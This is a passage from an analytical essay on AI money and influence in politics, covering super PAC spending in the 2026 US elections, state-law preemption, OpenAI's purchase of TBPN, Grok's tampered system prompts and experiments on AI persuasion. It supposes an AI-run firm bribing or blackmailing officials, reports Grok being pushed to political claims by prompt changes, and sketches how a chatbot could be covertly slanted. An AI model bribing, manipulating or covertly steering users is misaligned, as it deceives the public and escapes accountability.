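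LoPucki worried that an algorithm would not fear prison. This would make an AI-run firm's blackmail more credible. Montesinos could not release a tape without ruining himself, but an AI-run firm might lose only money or a licence. An official who understood this would be less willing to take the first bribe. The official would also have less protection if the firm broke its side of the deal, because the threat of reporting it would be weaker if nobody could jail its manager.

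The official would also have to trust the firm to pay next month. Montesinos stayed in his post for a decade and talked constantly of friendship. Thirteen of the generals and admirals in the 17 top military posts had been his classmates as cadets. An AI manager would have no such ties, and its owner might replace it with a newer model that knew nothing of the arrangement or refused to continue it. The firm could build trust slowly with small payments or hire a human go-between, but a go-between could betray the firm, as Pinchi Pinchi betrayed Montesinos.

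A bribery network gets harder to keep secret as it grows. Suppose each member, independently of the others, has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of exposing it (an invented figure). A network of 17 people would have about a 98 per cent chance of staying secret for a year, and a network of 1,600 about 20 per cent. With 10,000 people, exposure would be almost certain. Being able to run thousands of deals at once is therefore much less useful for bribery than for selling software. An AI-run firm could do without a human bookkeeper, but it would still need people to take its bribes, and its own records might be as damaging as Montesinos's tapes.

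An AI-run company would also have trouble paying bribes secretly. Montesinos took cash from a secret budget that Congress did not supervise and handed it over in briefcases. A company has accounts that auditors and tax inspectors can examine. Bitcoin would avoid the banks, but its network records every payment, and an official who suddenly became rich would still have to explain the money. The company could disguise bribes as advertising or consultancy fees, as companies run by people can. Where the law allows, it could instead spend openly on elections.

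An AI-run firm might also avoid most of these difficulties by doing what Lucchetti did. If one official already controls the judges, a company only needs to make a deal with him. It would not have to build a network or win the trust of dozens of people, though it could lose everything it had bought when he lost power.

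## AI companies' money in American politics

An AI-run firm could seek political influence in the United States without bribery, because American law lets companies spend unlimited sums on elections. AI companies, their founders and their investors already spend tens of millions of dollars this way. Because people manage these companies, their spending is evidence of what money from AI can buy, but not of how an AI manager would use it.

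### What *Citizens United* allows

In January 2008 Citizens United, a non-profit corporation, released a film about Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate. It wanted to offer the film free on cable television shortly before the primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. Federal law banned corporations from paying for such broadcasts, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2010. Corporations still may not give money to candidates, according to the Federal Election Commission's summary of the case, and advertisers must still say who paid.

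The Court held that a company does not corrupt a candidate by spending money independently, because they have made no deal. This is a reasonable point about bribery, but it doesn't address Thompson's concern about contributors who gain access without a deal. The Court also rejected the argument, from a 1990 ruling, that governments could limit corporate political spending because of the distorting effect of "immense aggregations of wealth". That argument closely resembles the fear about AI-run firms, but it is no longer a legal reason to limit their spending.

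The Court reasoned that shareholders who dislike their company's political spending can correct it by voting within the company. This part of its reasoning would fit an AI-run firm badly, because the company Bayern describes has no shareholders and nobody inside it could object.

USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* explains that super PACs came from a second case. Two months after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court ruled that gifts to a group that only spends independently of campaigns cannot corrupt a candidate either. Companies, unions and individuals can therefore give such a group unlimited amounts. A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor may be a non-profit that does not have to name its own.

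### Who pays

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them. In its first FEC report, Leading the Future reported receiving $50.3 million and spending $11.0 million by the end of 2025.

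Brockman gave as an individual. Wealth from an AI company can therefore enter politics through personal donations, which a rule limited to corporate spending would not cover.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It consists of three super PACs and a non-profit, Public First Action, which said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February, on condition that it did not use the money to influence federal elections. The condition does little, because the non-profit can spend Anthropic's money on public education and other donors' money on elections. Most of those donors are anonymous, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the group for this.

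Meta, the owner of Facebook, focused on state politics. It gave $45 million to a committee that can work in several states and $20 million to one for California, according to the committees' filings, reported in Freeman's *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (2026). The two committees returned $25 million of this over the summer, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments".

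Estimates of Leading the Future's spending depend on what each source counts. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on FEC records, puts the network's independent spending at $37.3 million in 50 races. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million, which may include state races and other costs. Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Both networks spent much less than Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the elections, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $166 million.

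AI companies also spend money on lobbying, meaning paid contact with officials. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta, an established company with a large Washington office, spent over $24 million in 2024, far more than the new AI laboratories.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a member of New York's state legislature who co-authored the RAISE Act, which places safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores.

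Bores lost on 23 June with 35 per cent of the vote, against 39 per cent for Micah Lasher. Spending alone does not explain his defeat, because Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him while Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The attacks gave Bores publicity as an advocate of regulation. The gap was four percentage points, so the $8.1 million in hostile advertising could have decided the race, but there is no way to know whether it did.

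Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the AI industry did not get an opponent of regulation either. But the industry might have sent a warning to other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that the bill could bring millions of dollars in attacks if he runs for Congress.

The warning cost the network donations. After the race, OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a second planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. AI companies depend on a small number of highly skilled employees, who can embarrass their managers and leave for a competitor. An AI-run firm without employees would not face this restraint.

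### What the money bought in November

In the general election on 3 November, candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 congressional races, although two contests were still too close to call when NDTV Profit published the count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence that it was more effective, because it had mostly chosen candidates who were going to win anyway. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

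Spending on a safe seat may make the winner more willing to take the funders' calls, which is the access Thompson describes, even though it doesn't change who sits in Congress. The advertisements often have little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one of the network's committees spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement didn't mention AI or tell voters what policy its sponsors wanted, though Gober presumably knew who had paid for it.

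The network did badly when it entered a competitive race. Its committees spent about $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats did well across the country that night, so Graham might have lost even without the network's backing.

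Even a successful candidate may not do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then publicly supported state AI regulation that the network's funders opposed. Montesinos could cut off a Peruvian congressman's next monthly payment, but a super PAC cannot take back advertisements it has already paid for and can only threaten to support somebody else next time.

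Campaigns also began to attack AI money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaigns used messages about holding technology companies to account. One advertisement attacked a North Carolina candidate for accepting help from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep using such messages, so its account of their success deserves some caution. But an exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. In October, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

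### If money buys so much, why is there so little?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, by the count Stan cites. That is less than 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025. If political spending reliably bought favourable laws, we would expect the companies to spend far more.

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder raised this puzzle about American politics in general in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). The federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year, while candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion over the two years of the 2000 election campaign. If contributions were an investment, their return would have to be enormous, and firms would keep giving more until it fell. The paper reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. Three-quarters of the results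 showed either no significant effect or less support for what donors wanted. The paper concluded that most people give because they enjoy taking part, as they would in a club.

This is a serious objection to the influence link, but a low price doesn't prove that the purchase was worthless. Montesinos bought a majority in Peru's Congress cheaply because its members were competing to sell. A company that needs only a few of the 535 votes in the US Congress may also be able to buy them cheaply.

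Threats cost even less, as Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argued in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). Suppose a super PAC has $8 million, enough to attack one legislator, and 50 legislators each believe they will be the target if they support a certain bill. If none of them supports it, the super PAC spends nothing. A researcher comparing its spending with their votes would find no connection, even though the money decided the vote. Leading the Future, which copied this method from Fairshake, had just over $20 million left after the election.

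The theory requires legislators to fear the money more than they fear voters, which was doubtful in 2026. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who led work on major state AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. The threat of spending against a legislator is also weaker when another group promises to pay for the legislator's defence.

There is better evidence that money buys access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to campaigns, but the group revealed this only to a randomly chosen set of offices. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference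 cannot come from donors being better informed or more polite. The experiment did not track whether the meetings affected any law.

Access is most useful to those who want to stop a bill. To become federal law, a bill must pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate. An opponent needs to stop it at only one of these points. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without those 60 votes.

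### The attempt to override state AI laws

Congress has been slow to regulate AI, so the states have acted first. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The industry's main response is to push for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) trace the fight from the summer of 2025.

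| Date | What happened | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | States kept their powers |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money | Pressure on states, but no law overturned |
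| 20 March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None without a statute |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws | None while it is a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | Two members of the House, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas | None unless it passes |
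| 19 November 2026 | Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed letting stricter state laws survive | Would reverse much of the original aim |

The FRONTIER Act shows how far the industry's position had weakened. An early draft in June already limited preemption to three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, compared with ten in the 2025 proposal. The bill covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November version uses "floor preemption", which means federal law would set a minimum. States could keep stronger rules, but those with weaker ones would have to accept the federal rules.

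Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A broad ban on state AI laws therefore looks unlikely. A strict federal law also looks unlikely, because Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

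### Was it capture?

Carpenter and Moss require anyone alleging capture to start by identifying a definite public interest. The industry has a respectable argument that federal preemption of state AI laws would serve that interest. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a complaint from Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, that some states make websites check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Fifty sets of rules could also hurt small firms more than large ones. Schruers's group estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

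Carpenter's standard is a statute that courts have upheld, which is hard to apply here because most state AI laws have not yet been challenged in court. A workable version might be that people should not lose a protection their state has enacted unless Congress replaces it with one at least as good. This test allows for a single set of national rules and still gives an accuser something to measure. A ban on state laws that put nothing in their place would fail the test, but floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, would pass.

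The next condition is that policy shifts away from that interest. Congress has not made such a shift. The Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously, and the leading House bill has moved towards protecting state laws. The president's order did shift federal policy by giving the Justice Department a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law even though the trade group had asked him to veto it.

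The last condition is that the industry tried to cause the shift and succeeded. It clearly tried, since Leading the Future openly campaigns for preemption. It is harder to say whether these efforts produced the president's order, but the timing suggests that the super PAC's election spending did not. Of the $11.0 million it spent in 2025, $10 million went to its two party committees on 15 December, four days after Trump signed the order. Most of its advertising therefore came too late to persuade him.

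Companies had other ways to reach the president, including gifts to his inauguration, meetings and the expectation of later support. But he also had his own reasons for the order, such as a dislike of regulation and a wish to stay ahead of China. Showing capture would require evidence that the order would have been weaker or absent without the companies' efforts, such as a company's draft that officials had adopted, and no such evidence is public.

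Colorado comes closer to passing the test, because a company acted directly against a rule and the rule became weaker. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it, so he might have welcomed a rewrite anyway.

The charge of capture therefore fails in Congress, because the policy did not shift. It also fails for the president's order, because the cause is unproven, and it remains arguable in Colorado. If the charge did succeed, the capture would be corrosive.

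However, the test measures changes in policy, so it can miss the influence of an industry that wants no federal law at all. Suppose 58 senators support a safety law that would benefit the public by $5 billion a year, and a donor persuades two others not to provide the last votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The public forgoes $5 billion a year, but policy stays the same. An accuser would have to show that the law would otherwise have passed, which is much harder than showing that an existing rule changed.

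### Companies on opposite sides

Anthropic has paid to oppose the policy that Brockman has paid to promote, which also complicates the idea of one industry capturing the government. In Peru, Montesinos was the only buyer, so a congressman who disliked his offer had nobody else to sell to, whereas an American politician can turn to the other network.

The two networks differ less than their advertisements suggest. According to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, both support some safeguards, including protection for children online, and they are not complete opposites even on preemption. They could compete over the details of regulation while agreeing that governments should not halt the development of more powerful AI, in which case a politician who wanted to halt it would get no help from either.

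Citation Needed notes that critics also suspect Anthropic of favouring rules that would help its own business. Under Stigler's theory, an established company likes regulation that newcomers cannot afford to obey. The FRONTIER Act would be poorly suited to shutting out newcomers, because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A start-up below that threshold would avoid the costs that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to bear. A rule requiring every AI developer to pay for the same audit would fit Stigler's theory better.

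In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

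The signing shows how easily these companies can reach the president. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the accord did not replace any binding federal rule. It would be stronger evidence if the companies later used the accord to persuade Congress that a law was unnecessary. Meta also gave $5 million towards Trump's new White House ballroom, according to The Daily Beast. Such a gift can please a president without going through a super PAC or buying any advertisements.

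The government has not always favored AI companies. The day after the signing, an official confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, Reuters (2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. An investigation can end without a penalty, but a fully captured agency would have little reason to start one. New York's RAISE Act still takes effect on 1 January 2027, despite Bores's defeat.

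Money is only part of how companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the channels of influence that worried them. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned their control of information. A regulator may have to ask a company how its model works because nobody else knows, and the company can then choose what to emphasise.

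This helps explain why a count of donations might understate the industry's influence. But the interviews record the concerns of 17 experts, not how much any policy changed. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, they only suggest where to look for evidence of capture.

### When AI does the lobbying

Human lobbyists did most of the work in these fights. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), the legal scholar John Nay tested whether AI could do some of it. He gave an OpenAI model the title and summary of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. If the model answered yes, it drafted a letter asking the sponsor to change the bill.

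The model was right 75.1 per cent of the time. This was only slightly better than a program that always answered "irrelevant", which would have been right 70.9 per cent of the time because most bills do not matter to most companies. An OpenAI model from earlier the same year was right only 52.2 per cent of the time, so the ability was new and improving fast. Nay did not test whether sending the letters would change anything.

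In a 2020 experiment, published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators about 32,000 emails on political issues, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered the students' emails slightly more often, by less than two percentage points. Their offices evidently could not tell, or did not care, which emails came from a machine. A reply is only a small success, though, and staff often send the same one to everybody.

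Models are much better now than they were then, and reading bills is the kind of work they do well. A company could have an AI agent read all 1,134 state AI bills from 2025, pick out the clauses that would cost it money and draft an amendment to each. Only a company with a large legal department could have done that in the past, but now a small charity could too, so cheap analysis may help groups that could never afford lobbyists more than it helps Meta.

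Mass letters are more open to abuse. An official who receives 20,000 different messages may believe that 20,000 people care. Such fraud is possible without AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet rules were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had supplied millions of them. Many of those comments repeated the same wording, which helped investigators find them, but a language model can write each one differently.

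Officials will probably give less weight to letters and more to things that are hard to fake, such as visits from constituents, known experts and donors. An AI-run firm could write better letters than anyone, but it would have no employees who vote in the district and nobody to meet a senator in person. It could give money to a super PAC, but the super PAC's managers would decide how to spend it.

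Lobbying by AI might also go undisclosed. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client employs or retains. A company whose software contacted officials might therefore argue that it had no lobbyist to register, even if the software wrote to every member of Congress daily. Congress could close this gap by requiring companies to report their contacts with officials, whether a person or a program makes them.

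## AI companies, news outlets and persuasion

Lobbyists and super PACs try to influence politicians. A company can also try to influence what voters learn by owning news outlets, paying them, or controlling the AI system that people ask about the news. AI companies have done all of these. People, not AI managers, made the decisions, as with the election spending.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live technology talk show that runs three hours every weekday. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman's OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN* reports that TBPN had 11 people, earned $5 million from advertising in 2025 and expected $30 million in 2026. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) relays reports that it was in the "low hundreds of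 millions".

OpenAI paid a lot for a small audience. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, put the audience at 70,000 viewers, according to Semafor's *Is X downranking TBPN clips?* (2026). If the price was $200 million, OpenAI paid nearly $2,900 per viewer. But Lehane called these viewers the "real center of Silicon Valley", and the show's guests have included the heads of Meta and Microsoft.

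OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the purchase agreement protected this. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

Other parts of the arrangement weaken the promise. The TBPN team reports to Lehane, and OpenAI also wants its help with communications and marketing outside the show, so a host might plan OpenAI's publicity one day and interview one of its critics the next. TBPN is also closing its advertising business, so it will depend on OpenAI for money. In Tegmark's story, the Omega Team likewise ran its news channels at a loss while it built viewers' trust.

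Lehane told Semafor that the show would be more effective if people understood it to be more independent. This gives OpenAI a good reason to leave the hosts alone on most days. It protects the hosts much less if they get a story that could seriously damage the company, because the damage might outweigh the value of the show's reputation.

Little is publicly known about how OpenAI has treated the show since buying it. The main dispute concerns Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and has been feuding with OpenAI. Semafor reported that some fans suspected X of showing TBPN's clips to fewer people after the sale, but it did not report any confirmation. If the fans were right, TBPN's reach depended partly on a rival of its new owner.

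There seems to be no published comparison of TBPN's coverage before and after OpenAI bought it, and making one would be difficult because the show was already friendly to the tech industry. The hosts "don't consider themselves journalists" and call themselves "tech-positive", according to a *New York Times* profile relayed in PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions*. One of them, John Coogan, had co-founded the drinks company Soylent with investment from Altman, according to TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN*. A friendly interview with Altman next year would therefore be weak evidence that the purchase had changed the show's coverage.

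OpenAI has less control over other shows. In October, one of its publicists interrupted a podcast interview as the host was asking Altman about a woman who had killed herself after talking to ChatGPT. The interruption became a news story in James (2026), *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide*.

### Do owners change the news?

The best evidence that owners change the news comes from American local television. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) examines what happened when Sinclair, a large broadcasting company with a conservative reputation, bought a group of stations in September 2017. Ten of these stations, in seven markets, made their own news programmes.

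The political scientists collected transcripts from 743 stations across the country, about 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes each. Software sorted the segments by topic and measured political slant by comparing the stations' phrases with those that members of Congress used.

Martin and McCrain compared the ten stations Sinclair bought with other stations in the same markets, a method called difference-in-differences. They needed this comparison because the news itself changed that autumn, which could also have changed the ten stations' coverage. The other stations cut their coverage of national politics by about 1.3 percentage points of airtime, while the Sinclair stations raised theirs by about 1.7 points. The estimated effect of the purchase is the difference between these changes, 3 points.

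In a half-hour programme, 3 percentage points is a little under a minute. The average station gave national politics about 12 per cent of its time, so this was a rise of 25 per cent. Local politics lost roughly 25 seconds. The slant of national coverage moved to the right by about one standard deviation (a measure of how much local stations typically differ), which is large for a local station but small compared with the ideological range in Congress.

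Viewers had not asked for this change, and the audience probably shrank slightly, by around 600 households per programme, although it may not have shrunk at all. Martin and McCrain suggest that viewers stayed because a news programme also includes weather, sport and crime. They also think that cost explains part of the change, since Sinclair can make one national segment and show it in dozens of cities. Sinclair even increased its coverage of scandals about Donald Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have wanted to keep off the air.

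Other owners behave differently. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) examined 216 purchases by the three largest owners of American stations. Sinclair cut mentions of local places and politicians by around 10 per cent, Nexstar increased them by about as much, and Gray made no significant difference. The purchases also had no significant effect on whether people knew who represented them in Congress. Most markets have several stations that produce news, and American rules generally stop one company from owning two of the top four, so a purchase changed only one of the programmes people could watch.

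These studies make OpenAI's promise to TBPN look less reliable, because a new owner changed the news within three months and lost few viewers. They don't show that OpenAI will do the same, since Sinclair openly sends its stations segments they must broadcast, while OpenAI has publicly promised not to interfere.

### Paying publishers

AI companies also pay news publishers for the right to train models on their articles or show them in answers. Most of the contracts are secret. One of the largest with a reported value is OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp publishes. About $50 million a year is half a per cent of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion, so the company could afford to lose it. A small newspaper that relied on an AI company for a tenth of its income would be in a much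 weaker position.

It is unclear whether this money softens coverage, but research on advertising gives some reason to worry. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, found that American newspapers gave less coverage to car safety recalls when the manufacturer had advertised with them more regularly. Competition between newspapers for readers reduced this bias. A licensing fee resembles advertising in that the company paying it can decline to renew.

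Publishers have also taken AI companies to court. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission, and eight other newspapers sued the same companies in April 2024. News Corp's subsidiaries sued Perplexity, an AI search company, a few months after News Corp made its deal with OpenAI. In 2025 the *Times* licensed its articles to Amazon while its case against OpenAI continued.

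News publishers' lawsuits against AI companies suggest that the companies haven't captured the press, since a captured press would be unlikely to sue. But the lawsuits are about payment and permission, and a publisher may sue mainly to get a better price. Suing also gives a newspaper a financial reason to be harder on the company, so a reader might discount its coverage too.

*The Atlantic* licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024, and its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, hosts a podcast called "The Most Interesting Thing in AI". The podcast has caused friction at the magazine, according to *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (Tani, 2026). This suggests that colleagues are willing to object to what their chief executive does, but it doesn't show that the deal affected any article.

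### Changing Grok's instructions

The most direct way to influence what people learn is to control the system that answers their questions. Musk controls both X, where millions of people read the news, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. X's users often ask Grok in public whether a post is true, so he also controls the tool they use to check what they read there.

A chatbot works from a system prompt, a set of instructions that its developer adds before each conversation. The developer can rewrite the prompt in minutes, and the change affects every answer at once. In February 2025, users who asked Grok about its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had made the change without authorisation, and reversed it.

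On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. According to the xAI statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), somebody bypassed the company's normal review at about 3:15 that morning and changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

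xAI promised more checks, and Grok's prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then removed that instruction. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR, for *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. An owner who tries to tilt a chatbot slightly may therefore get something much more extreme.

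The public can't check xAI's explanation for the May incident, because the company did not name the person responsible. Either the explanation is true and one employee could change the political answers of a chatbot used by millions, or the company misled its users about who ordered the change. The change lasted only hours because the chatbot's answers were obviously out of place, such as one about South Africa in reply to a question about baseball.

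A company could use its chatbot to sway people without telling it to say anything false. For example, it could instruct the chatbot to mention the cost of regulation first whenever somebody asked about AI laws, and to leave the benefits until the last paragraph. No single user would notice anything odd, but researchers could find the pattern by putting the same 1,000 questions to several chatbots each week and comparing the answers. Requiring the company to publish its prompt would not be enough, because a developer can also change a model's answers through training, which would not show up in the prompt.

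### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

Control over a chatbot's answers matters politically only if the answers change what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this so far. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

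Talking to the AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that AI had written. The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear, added less than one point. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The checkers rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model that was told to make things up made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. More likely, a model that produces claims very quickly also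 makes more mistakes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant discussed a British policy for a median of 14 minutes with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

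| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still did better. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

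Participants were very bad at noticing false claims, and were hardly more likely to think a persuader was lying when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate. A company that wanted to mislead people could not count on falsehoods to persuade them better, but it wouldn't lose much by using them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Donations are a more convincing measure than ratings because people gave up real money, though very little of it.

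Most of the effects faded. The researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

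### From a paid conversation to the public

Participants in these experiments earned about £12 an hour for their attention, whereas voters can close the window at any time. Suppose a company persuades 500,000 people, in a country with 50 million adults, to spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with its AI. If the effects matched those in the experiments, average opinion nationwide would move by about 0.13 points at first and by about 0.02 points ten months later. To achieve more, the company would have to reach far more people or talk to the same people repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect than one.

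A company can reach people much more easily if they already use its chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people bring their own questions to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Sinclair's viewers tolerated a change in political coverage because they also wanted the weather. People who rely on a chatbot for homework or recipes might similarly tolerate a slanted answer about a tax. But the models in the experiments openly argued for a position, and a chatbot that did so in every conversation would be easy to catch. A subtler slant would probably persuade less per conversation, and the experiments don't show how much less.

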